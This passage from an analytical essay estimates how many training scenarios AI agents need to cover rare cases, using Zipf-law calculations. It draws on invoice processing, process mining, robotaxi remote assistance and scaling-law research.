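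People also choose which tasks to give an AI model. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Users presumably notice this and keep some long or awkward tasks for themselves, and people who left disappointed are no longer in the data. If rare cases are harder, the logs will contain too few of them. Casual requests, such as those for haikus or party food, have the opposite effect because they add variety unrelated to work. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

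Some answers in the same survey suggest what the missing cases are. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than respondents in their first year did, by about ten percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. Experienced people may give lower estimates because they have had years to learn how many unusual cases their job involves, or because their jobs are harder.

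Another problem for a developer whose agent will work at one firm is that a log from millions of users tends to look less concentrated than the work of any single office. Among people who had used Claude for at least six months, the ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of conversations. The share was 22.2% among newer users, but the February figure for all users was 19%. The likely reason is that each group has different favourite tasks. Combining groups can never give the overall top ten a larger share than the groups' own top tens have on average.

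Task frequencies also change over the year. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled only May would build too few tax scenarios for April. The Good-Turing estimate from the May log would not reveal this shortfall, because it is valid only if future cases come from the same distribution as the log.

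### Variants in company records

A firm's own records can show some of the variety inside a task. Process mining, the study of such records, starts from a log in which each entry records a case, a step and a time. Each distinct sequence of steps is called a trace variant. For example, if the goods arrive before the invoice in one purchase and after it in another, the two purchases follow different variants. Van der Aalst writes that 20% of the variants often account for 80% of the cases, and that many of the remaining cases follow a unique sequence.

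This "80/20 rule" fits distributions with very different tails. In a Zipf list of 1,000 variants with *s* = 1, the top 200 account for 79% of cases. Van der Aalst's filtered log of 14,992 cases has a light tail, but its top fifth of variants account for about the same share. If a developer covers twice as many variants, coverage rises to 96% in the log but only to 88% in the Zipf list.

Imgrund, Fischer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Managing the Long Tail of Business Processes* that a firm's central managers can look after only a few important processes. The many less valuable ones go without attention, although together they offer a lot of room for improvement. In the lecture *The Long Tail of Business Processes*, Janiesch (2022) gave the example of a medium-sized firm with 235 processes important enough to have an owner. With conventional methods, the firm would manage fewer than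 5% of these at a time.

In *On the Composition of the Long Tail of Business Processes*, Fischer, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) defined indicators for ranking processes automatically from data on how they had run. They then used process mining on records from several companies to examine how the value of each process was spread over its variants. Both this distribution and the potential for improvement were long-tailed across companies and indicators. Variants in the tail occurred less often and involved fewer customer contacts but more stakeholders.

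This is better evidence than a rule of thumb, since the pattern recurred in different firms. But a developer can't use it to estimate *s*, because the study measured how value is distributed, which may not match how cases are distributed, and because "long tail" can mean several things. Janiesch contrasts the term with the 80/20 rule and uses it when the tail holds more than half of the total. If the head is the top fifth of 1,000 types, a Zipf list with *s* = 0.5 meets that definition, because its head holds 43% of cases. A list with *s* = 1 does not, even though 31% of its cases fall outside the 100 most common types.

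The larger number of stakeholders would make scenarios from the tail more expensive to build. If a variant involves a buyer, a warehouse, a supplier and someone in the legal department, the environment has to imitate all of them or leave out part of the problem. These scenarios also cover fewer cases, so the added cost would make coverage per dollar fall faster than the formulas in the second section imply.

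### Which variants are worth automating

Van der Aalst uses the frequency curve to divide work into three zones. The most common and most standardised variants justify changing the firm's information systems to handle them without human involvement. The middle variants are common enough to be tedious but too rare to justify the cost of such a change. He assigns these to robotic process automation, in which software robots click and type in existing programs as a clerk would. People keep the rest. He calls it "pointless" to try to automate this work because there are too few cases to learn what people do, and the decision may depend on a conversation or on other facts that no system has recorded.

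The boundaries depend on price. Van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, argues that software robots shift the limit of what is worth automating because the firm can leave its existing systems alone. A variant pays for itself if the number of times it comes up, multiplied by the saving per case, exceeds the cost of automating it. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, the last rank worth automating is then proportional to

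(number of cases × saving per case ÷ cost per variant)^(1/*s*).

Suppose a firm handles 100,000 invoices a year, of 1,000 types with *s* = 1, and saves $2 on each invoice that an agent handles. The firm wants to recover the cost of preparing the agent for each type within a year. If that cost is $2,000, a type has to come up at least 1,000 times a year. The top 13 types do, and they make up 42% of invoices. If the cost is $200, a type has to come up only 100 times, so the agent can handle the top 133 types, or 73% of invoices. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 for a single training task, so uncertainty about the price is enough on its own to move the agent's share of invoices between 42% and 73%.

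Cheaper scenarios extend automation most where the tail is heaviest. If the price falls tenfold, the firm can go about three times further down the list at *s* = 2, ten times further at *s* = 1, and a hundred times further at *s* = 0.5 if the list is long enough.

Van der Aalst wrote about robots that people mostly program by hand. He describes AI in such products as largely limited to jobs like reading scanned text and sorting documents. An agent that can interpret a supplier's email might move his boundary again, as software robots moved the previous one, but his objection about missing information would still apply. If someone paid an invoice early because of a phone call that nobody wrote down, neither a robot nor a developer building scenarios from the log will find the reason there.

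Van der Aalst also cautions that a common variant can be a bad way of working. If clerks routinely pay first and get approval afterwards, a developer who builds scenarios strictly in order of frequency will train the agent to do the same. Some rare variants, on the other hand, are sensible responses to unusual problems. He therefore wants analysts to decide whether each variant is desirable before they automate it. Some steps have to stay with people in any case, because they are physical or because regulations require human approval.

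### Frequency, time and value

Coverage is the share of cases handled, regardless of how long each one takes. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst applies the 80/20 rule to effort as well. He writes that roughly 80% of cases are simple and that the other 20%, which managers and software tend to neglect, use 80% of an organisation's resources. On these figures, a difficult case takes on average about 16 times as much effort as a simple one. An agent that handled only the simple cases would reach 80% coverage but save at most 20% of the resources.

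Suppose both of his rules hold for 100 variants, and the 20 most common ones contain all the simple cases. Those 20 variants then use 20% of the resources, and the other 80 use the remaining 80%, so variants in both groups use an average of 1% each. A variant from the top 20 accounts for 16 times as many cases as one from the tail, but it takes the same effort on average, so returns measured in effort do not diminish from the first group to the second. Both rules are rough, and common cases are not always simple, so no firm should expect these exact numbers. But the example shows how coverage can level off while most of the possible savings remain.

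Measurements of AI use also give different rankings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes Anthropic's November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions in research, but Anthropic estimated that it takes up only 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results than data analysis. A developer who allocated scenarios by number of sessions would build more for data analysis than either of the other measures would justify.

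Computing use is also uneven across tasks. Anthropic's June report measures it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In conversations about work, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Explanations are the most common output, but one app uses about as many tokens as 15 of them. Token use also rises loosely with an occupation's wage. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

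Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. By this measure, the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November and February, mainly because simple factual questions increased and coding moved to the API. The top ten tasks' combined share fell by five percentage points over the same months, so some of the tail that appeared in February consisted of requests that few firms would pay to automate.

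O\*NET classifies a task as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0. Frequency is not a criterion, so a task that accountants do once a year can be core, and one that they do every hour can be left out if they rate it as unimportant.

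## Do driving and office work need the same coverage?

Nobody has published a reliable Zipf exponent for driving or for office work, so we don't know which has the heavier tail. Even if the exponents were equal, a developer would probably need far more scenarios for a car than for an invoice agent, because mistakes on the road are more serious and leave less time for a person to step in.

| | Driving | Office work |
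|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Miles or short recorded scenes | Cases, conversations or single requests |
| Measured so far | Total share of unusual driving (0.03% of miles at Waymo) | Share of the ten most common tasks given to Claude (19% to 33%) |
| Cost of a mistake | Anything from a delay to a death | Usually rework, occasionally a large payment |
| Reversible? | Not after a crash | Often, until money or a message leaves the firm |
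| Time to ask for help | Seconds, unless the car can stop safely | Minutes to days |
| Speed of change | Daily, with roadworks and weather | With new rules, software and seasons |

The two measurements have different units. A taxi ride compares better with an office task, such as processing an invoice, than a mile does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles per ride. If unusual miles were spread evenly across rides, about one ride in 310 would include one. This rate still isn't comparable with the share of requests outside Claude's top ten tasks, because Waymo's reviewers picked out strange driving, whereas most requests outside the top ten are ordinary.

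Office mistakes are easier to undo than driving mistakes. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions by agents, such as editing a file or sending an email, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where old versions of a file are easy to restore, so the share may be higher in a payments department. Even at 0.8%, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action if these occurred at random, though they probably cluster in certain jobs.

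Driving and office work both keep changing. Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations they have no scripted response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In office work, a firm usually knows in advance when its own rules or software will change, so a developer can prepare scenarios for the change. But such a change can affect every case at once, as when a new form replaces the old one overnight.

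### How much coverage is enough?

Suppose an agent saves *v* on each case it handles correctly, loses *L* on each case it gets wrong, and fails on exactly the uncovered cases. It breaks even when

uncovered share = *v* ÷ (*v* + *L*).

With the previous section's saving of $2 per invoice and a loss of $50 per mistake, the agent breaks even at an uncovered share of 3.8%. If each mistake cost $20,000, the break-even share would be 0.01%. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) reason the same way about a self-driving car in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. If one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, the car is worth deploying only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles.

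For types built in order of frequency with *s* = 1.5, the formula in the second section gives an uncovered share of about 0.77/√*m* after *m* types. Each tenfold reduction in that share therefore takes a hundred times as many types. The table also covers a lighter and a heavier tail.

| Uncovered share allowed | Types needed at *s* = 2 | At *s* = 1.5 | At *s* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 59 | 5.7 billion |
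| 1% | 61 | 5,900 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.1% | 610 | 590,000 | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| One in a million | 610,000 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁵⁹ |

At *s* = 1.5 and $200 per task, 90% coverage costs about $12,000 and 99.9% costs about $117 million. Reaching 99.9999% would cost about $117 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

The required coverage matters as much as the tail. Leaving only one in a million situations uncovered at *s* = 2 takes about as many types as leaving 0.1% uncovered at *s* = 1.5. Even a lenient target of 90% coverage is out of reach at *s* = 1.1.

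A strict target is also harder to verify. Koopman estimated that verifying a rate of one mishap per 100 million miles would take a billion test miles, whereas a few hundred invoices are enough to check a 1% target.

### Handing rare situations to people

No developer will build 600 billion scenarios. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect admitted this, because they let the computer do most of the driving and have it contact a person when its confidence is low. These remote assistants generally answer questions, such as whether a traffic light is red, or suggest a path around an obstacle, rather than steer the car. Koopman gives four conditions for this arrangement to be safe.

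1. The car must know when to ask.
2. The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the request. A live picture of someone lying on the ground may not show whether a car hit them or they tripped.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
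4. The assistant must seldom be wrong, because the car may be unable to detect the mistake. A car that couldn't tell the colour of a light has no good way to check the answer.

Koopman considers knowing when to ask a huge technical challenge, since machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't trained on. He gives an example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. As with the hand on the stop-sign pole, the combination felt odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash too thin for him to see, and he would have hit the leash if he had driven between the dog and the person.

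The car also has to stay safe while it waits. In the slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) makes reducing the risk part of the first step, before the car calls for help. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks are supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the motorway, if no assistant responds.

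Aurora was one of seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, summarises their answers. Average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Transmission is a small part of the wait. Waymo told the senator by letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 metres each second. A remote assistant can therefore help a car that has slowed or stopped, but can't prevent an imminent collision. Waymo also wrote that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions.

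A self-driving car can request human help at the right moment and still fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January, two months after Waymo installed its school-bus fix. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

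All seven companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office says the incident casts doubt on this. The office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information. Both seem unlikely. The assistant was in Michigan, while the Waymo assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and a short transmission delay wouldn't hide a stationary bus. A human mistake is more likely. The car had already correctly stopped, so the advice made the outcome worse.

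Even so, the computer and assistant together seem to avoid serious harm most of the time. Waymo's letter reports that over its first 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. If one mile in 3,100 is unusual, about 41,000 of those miles would be long-tail driving. The cars evidently got through nearly all of them safely, perhaps because they applied what they had learned elsewhere, slowed down, or got help.

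The uncovered share is therefore not the same as the failure rate. If *q* is the fraction of uncovered situations in which the system neither copes nor gets effective help, then

failure rate from uncovered situations = uncovered share × *q*.

If *q* is 1%, a developer can meet a one-in-a-million failure target with an uncovered share of one in 10,000. At *s* = 1.5, this reduces the number of types to cover from 600 billion to 59 million. That number is still large, but no plausible increase in the number of scenarios would achieve as much.

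### How often cars ask

The rate of requests per mile would give some idea of how much driving still depends on people, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo says in its letter that the rate has fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets.

In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Gizmodo, citing the company, reported that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Some sessions began before the car needed help, so the rate overstates how often cars were stuck.

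Waymo's staffing puts a loose upper limit on how often its cars can request help. In February it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. That is 11,760 hours of assistance a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each of the four million miles driven. Waymo could therefore have handled requests as often as Cruise did if each took less than about 45 seconds. These figures may be out of date, since by September Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

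The cars probably send requests about much more than rare situations. If they sent one request for each mile that Waymo's reviewers would call long-tail, they would send about 1,300 a week, or eight an hour, which one assistant at a time could probably handle. In its letter, Waymo mentions requests as routine as checking whether a car is occupied or clean. A company also needs spare staff for busy periods, so the number of assistants is a poor measure of the tail.

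### Many requests at once

Staffing for the average rate works only if requests are fairly independent. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived together and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

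A queue can grow quickly under such conditions. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute, and requests arrive at 200 a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about 13 minutes to reach an assistant, which is too late even if the assistant then answers at the usual speed.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The developer had prepared for dark traffic lights, and the trouble came from too many requests for confirmation. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

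Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Fewer requests for help mean shorter queues, but the cars then have to be right more often on their own.

### What recognition is worth in an office

An invoice can usually wait without endangering anyone, so the main question in an office is how much work people still have to do. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month (the figures are invented). The agent has 90% coverage and gets every familiar invoice right. A clerk needs 5 minutes for a familiar invoice and 15 for an unfamiliar one, so without the agent the work takes 900 × 5 + 100 × 15 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. A mistake that nobody catches at the time takes an hour to fix.

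| What the agent does with unfamiliar invoices | Hours of human work | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises all 100 and passes them on | 25 | 75 |
| Recognises 80, but also passes on 5% of familiar invoices | 44 | 56 |
| Recognises none, so clerks check every result for 2 minutes | 58 | 42 |
| Recognises none, and clerks correct the mistakes later | 100 | 0 |

An agent that covers 90% of invoices can save three quarters of the work or none of it, depending on how well it recognizes the invoices it can't handle. Even if it recognizes all of them, it saves less than 90% of the work, because those invoices take longer to process.

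An agent that never recognised unfamiliar invoices would need 97.5% coverage to save 75 hours without checks, since it would then make 25 mistakes that take an hour each. At *s* = 1.5, that means building about 940 types, roughly 16 times the 59 needed with perfect recognition.

When an agent should ask a clerk for help depends on what a mistake costs. If asking takes 15 minutes of the clerk's time, which costs $10, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost exceeds $10. That means asking when the chance is above 20% for a $50 mistake and above 0.05% for a $20,000 mistake.

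*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a fuller version of this rule for a small model that can pass work to a stronger one. The small model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over the task when doing so has the higher expected value. The paper proves that the method's success depends on calibration, meaning that when the model estimates a 10% chance of failure, it should fail about one time in ten. Checking calibration for failure chances around 0.05% takes many thousands of comparable cases, which rare situations don't supply.

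Tests of office-like work suggest that agents are often bad at judging when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) alters software and database tasks by removing information, making requests ambiguous or adding contradictions, and gives agents a tool for asking a human. With complete information, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. The benchmark also penalises needless questions, because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than a person doing the work by hand.

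These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better. The missing information was not necessarily rare, so the test measures whether an agent notices that information is missing, rather than whether it recognises a new type of situation. Training can improve this judgement, as rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for well-chosen questions made it better at asking for help.

A separate rule can also determine whether the agent makes a request. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) tested learned rules in medical information gathering, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The rules controlled the rate of missed requests and led to far fewer unnecessary ones than letting agents decide for themselves. These results don't settle how well such a rule works in situations unlike those it was trained on, which matters most for the tail.

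Many of the questions agents ask in ordinary use have little to do with unfamiliar situations. When Anthropic's coding agent stopped work, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

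Office agents also compete for people's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human. Each can search existing records, do work that doesn't need the missing information, or ask. Giving an agent more independent work can make it ask sooner, presumably because it has something to do while it waits, and this increases demand on the human. The paper mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' thresholds for handing a case to a person when it is short of staff. This keeps queues manageable, but at busy times an agent may handle a case alone that it would otherwise have handed over.

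### Where office work may be harder

Waymo can install a fix on all its cars, and most of what the cars learn about stop signs applies in every American city. Some driving conventions are local, but anyone who drives in the area can observe them. Koopman lists chairs that reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

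Sometimes only two or three people know an office convention. A clerk may know, for example, that one supplier always bills a month early and that the firm pays anyway. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* cites Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, for the point that agents have no access to such knowledge. If each of 1,000 firms had 50 unique conventions, a developer serving all of them would face 50,000 extra types of situation, and training scenarios built for one firm would be of little use for another. An agent may also fail to recognise these cases as unfamiliar, because the early bill looks like any other invoice.

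Office mistakes can also stay hidden for longer than driving mistakes. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, but a wrong tax rate may go unnoticed until an audit. If an agent mishandles the tax on 5% of 1,000 invoices a month, it will make 600 mistakes in a year. Until an audit finds them, the firm's log lists them as completed cases, so the agent's measured success rate is too high, and a developer who builds new scenarios from the log may copy the mistakes into the reference solutions.

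Random checks shorten the delay. If a type of mistake affects 1% of invoices, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and takes 10 hours at two minutes per invoice. For a mistake that affects one invoice in 10,000, the same chance requires 30,000 checks, or 1,000 hours. A firm therefore has to look for rare and expensive mistakes directly, for instance by having a person confirm every change of bank details.

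## What changes in theory when learning carries over between situations?

The coverage formulas assume that a system learns each situation type only from its own examples. Novikov suggests arranging situations in a hierarchy as one way to drop that assumption. How much transfer helps depends on what the situations have in common. In some models, transfer makes a billion situations feasible to cover, while in others it hardly changes how fast returns diminish.

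### Scenarios that also cover their neighbours

Suppose that each scenario prepares the system for *g* types instead of one, and that those types are about equally common. An agent that has practised on invoices with a wrong German tax rate might also cope with wrong French and Italian ones. A developer who builds *m* scenarios in order of frequency then covers the top *gm* types, which leaves

*U* ≈ *c*/(*s* − 1) × (*gm*)^(−(*s*−1)).

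This is the earlier formula divided by *g*^(*s*−1). With random draws, drawing any of the *g* types covers the whole group. That has the same effect as drawing *g* times as many cases, so the uncovered share falls by a factor of *g*^((*s*−1)/*s*). The table shows both factors for *g* = 100.

| Exponent *s* | Reduction in uncovered share, types built in order | Reduction with random draws | Scenarios needed to halve what remains |
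|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 2 times as many |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 4 times as many |
| 1.1 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1,024 times as many |

The last column is the same as it was without transfer, because *g* doesn't affect the exponent. Transfer of this kind lowers the cost of coverage, but not how fast that cost grows as coverage rises. At *s* = 1.5, the cost of 99.9% coverage drops from about $117 million to $1.2 million, but each further tenfold reduction in the uncovered share still costs a hundred times as much. At *s* = 1.1, even 90% coverage would take 57 million scenarios, or $11 billion at $200 each.

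The benefit of transfer also depends on the neighbours being about as common as the type the developer built. Suppose instead that a million types, with *s* = 1.5, fall at random into 10,000 families of 100, and that one scenario covers a whole family. Building for the 1,000 most common families would then reduce the uncovered share by only about 12% compared with no transfer. Each scenario covers 99 extra types, but nearly all are very rare, and nine tenths of the rare types belong to families the developer hasn't covered.

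Hutter expected the exponent to survive this sort of generalisation. If one can divide situations in advance into cells of similar cases, he writes, his analysis nearly applies to the cells. He thought it more plausible, though, that the division would change as the data grew, and this would affect the exponent. If *g* increased in proportion to *m*, for example, the uncovered share at *s* = 1.5 would fall as 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*, and a developer could halve it by doubling the number of scenarios instead of quadrupling it. So a developer would want to know whether a scenario covers more new types late in training than it did early on. (The next section looks at measurements of transfer.)

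### Combinations of shared skills

Many situations differ only in how they combine the same elements. An invoice may be in a foreign currency, lack an order number and come from a new supplier, and an agent that can handle each of these might handle all three together. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and each situation requires three different skills in a particular order. There are then 1,000 × 999 × 998, or about a billion, possible situations. At $200 per task, building a task for every situation would cost about $200 billion, while building one for every skill would cost $200,000.

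Returns then increase for a while instead of diminishing. A system needs all three skills to handle a situation, so if the skills are equally common, coverage is roughly the cube of the fraction of skills learned. The first hundred skills cover 0.1% of situations, the first five hundred cover about 12%, and the last hundred add 27 percentage points. A developer would therefore be mistaken to stop early because new scenarios seemed to achieve nothing.

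All this requires the system to combine skills reliably. If it applies each skill correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets 97% of three-skill situations right, but only 74% of jobs that need thirty skills in a row.

A more basic objection is that people usually use "edge case" to mean an unusual combination of ordinary elements. In Koopman's stop-sign example, a car that handles pedestrians and stop signs correctly may still do the wrong thing when a construction worker holds the sign. The correct response to the combination can't be worked out from the correct responses to its parts. Software engineers have a similar problem with components that pass their own tests but fail when connected.

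The hope and the objection can both be right. Suppose one combination in a thousand is an exception of this kind, and each exception occurs about as often as any other combination. A thousand skill scenarios would then bring coverage to 99.9%, but progress would almost stop there because each of the roughly one million remaining exceptions would need its own scenario. Spending $20 million on scenarios for a tenth of them would reduce the uncovered share from 0.1% to 0.09%.

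The exceptions hardly matter for the invoice agent that breaks even at 3.8% uncovered, but they could be most of the remaining work for a car that must not fail more than once in 100 million miles. How much they matter depends on how often they occur, not just on how many there are. With six skills per situation instead of three, there would be about 10¹⁸ combinations and 10¹⁵ exceptions, but the exceptions would still make up only one case in a thousand, or less if they tended to be rarer than other combinations. A developer therefore needs to estimate how often a combination requires something that can't be predicted from its parts, and I know of no theory that gives that rate.

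### Skills with a tail of their own

In the calculation above, all skills were equally common. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law instead, the heavy tail returns. When a small share *u* of skill use is uncovered, a situation that needs three skills is uncovered with probability 1 − (1 − *u*)³, or about 3*u*. As training scenarios are added, this probability falls with the same exponent as *u*.

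Michaud and colleagues built their quantization model on skills of this kind. Each skill is indivisible, so a network either has it or lacks it, and networks learn the most useful skills first. One skill might be continuing a numbered list. A network that has it can continue lists it has never seen, so transfer is complete among situations that share a skill. The error still falls only as *m*^(−(*s*−1)), where *m* is the number of skills learned, because knowing how to continue a list doesn't help with a rare fact about chemistry.

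Their test with artificial subtasks, described earlier, had this structure built in. They also looked for it in Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the six smaller models, error fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which implies *s* = 1.083 if each skill takes up the same number of parameters. To measure *s* separately, they took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly training on each one would change the model's parameters. Many of the groups matched recognizable skills, such as continuing number sequences. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell with a slope of about 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

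Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so it is consistent with the prediction. The agreement is too loose to help much with planning, because halving the uncovered share takes about 4,200 times as many skills at *s* = 1.083 and 18 times as many at 1.24. They also found that the error on most individual predictions fell at several model sizes rather than in one jump. This could mean that most predictions need several skills or, as they acknowledge, that learning is gradual and there are no discrete units.

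The model also predicts that if error falls with model size with exponent α, it should fall with the amount of data with exponent α/(1 + α), which is always smaller. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, instead measured a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for size (0.076). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, found 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, fairly close to the predicted 0.25. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate that fit with 240 data points, puts the data exponent at 0.37, again larger than the size exponent, which its other figures imply is about 0.35. The simplest version of the model therefore doesn't describe language models well, although the fault may lie in its assumption that extra parameters merely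 provide room for more skills, rather than in the Zipf tail.

### Rare rules and the kind of task

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied combinations and rare skills together. They generated data from an artificial grammar in which a class label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into a few more, and so on down to the visible input. Every symbol has a fixed list of expansion rules, and in one layer the rules' frequencies follow Zipf's law. A network that has learned the rules can correctly classify inputs it has never seen.

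When the task was to name the class, the error eventually fell with the exponent (*s* − 1)/*s*, the same as for a learner that only memorises. The networks still generalised, since almost none of the test inputs would have appeared in training. But they could not infer a rare rule from common ones, and in the theory an input counts as solved only if the network has learned every rule that produced it. Convolutional networks, a type often used for images, closely followed the predicted curves.

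The power-law decline starts later when the grammar has more layers. With 100 symbols per layer and 100 rules per symbol, it starts only well after about 10,000 examples for a two-layer grammar and about a million for a three-layer one. If real work has a similar structure, a developer could add scenarios for a long time with little visible benefit before the usual diminishing returns began.

When the task was to predict the next symbol, the error again fell as a power law, but the exponent depended on the layers of the grammar and not on *s*. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on a four-layer grammar for which their theory gives an exponent of 1/3. The measured curves agreed with this prediction whether all rules were equally common or one rule had all the probability. With more data, a network can detect fainter connections between symbols that are further apart, so it can use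 more context, and the growth of this usable context determines how fast the error falls. Rare rules still take more data to learn, but they change the level that the error approaches rather than how fast it gets there. The Zipf exponent returned only in a grammar with a single layer, where a network has no longer-range context to use.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, a later paper, applies the same idea to real text. In its formula, the data exponent is γ/(2β), where γ describes how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer, and β describes how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance. γ was 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The formula contains no Zipf exponent and nothing fitted to the learning curves, yet it closely matched the curves of small language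 models trained on each collection. Dębowski defends an argument that does start from Zipf's law and goes through vocabulary growth and the predictability of long passages. The paper on real text calls his model of language "highly stylized", and its own test against trained models is the better evidence so far.

The classification result seems more relevant to coverage, because recognising a stopped school bus or a duplicate invoice means giving one right answer about a whole situation, and a missing rule can make that answer wrong. If so, a curve measured on next-word prediction is a poor guide to how quickly an agent will master rare cases. But agents also take long sequences of actions, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* does find that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law when a system plays Connect Four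 or Pentago against itself, so a heavy tail can arise during reinforcement learning without anyone designing it in. Board positions are situations rather than skills, though, and many may call for the same skill.

### When common cases drown out rare ones

In the theory so far, carrying learning over between situations either helps or has no effect. But a network uses the same parameters for all its skills, so training on one case can interfere with what it is learning about another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that this interference makes rare cases much harder to learn than their low frequency alone would make them.

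The argument starts from the fact that many driving situations have more than one correct action. A driver may safely go left or right around an obstacle, but a recording shows only one choice. Even if a network already treats both choices as acceptable, training on the recording pushes it towards the one shown. Training adjusts the network after each example or small batch, so these pushes never stop. The argument below considers their effect on a rare type of situation with frequency *p*.

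1. In *T* training steps the type turns up about *pT* times. Each time, it pushes the relevant part of the network in the same direction, so the useful pushes add up to about *pT*.
2. Common cases push in random directions. If each input consists of *d* numbers, only about 1/√*d* of a random push falls on the part that matters for the rare type. Random pushes partly cancel, so after *T* steps they add up to about √(*T*/*d*).
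3. The network learns the type once the useful pushes outweigh the random ones. This requires *pT* > √(*T*/*d*), or *T* > 1/(*dp*²).

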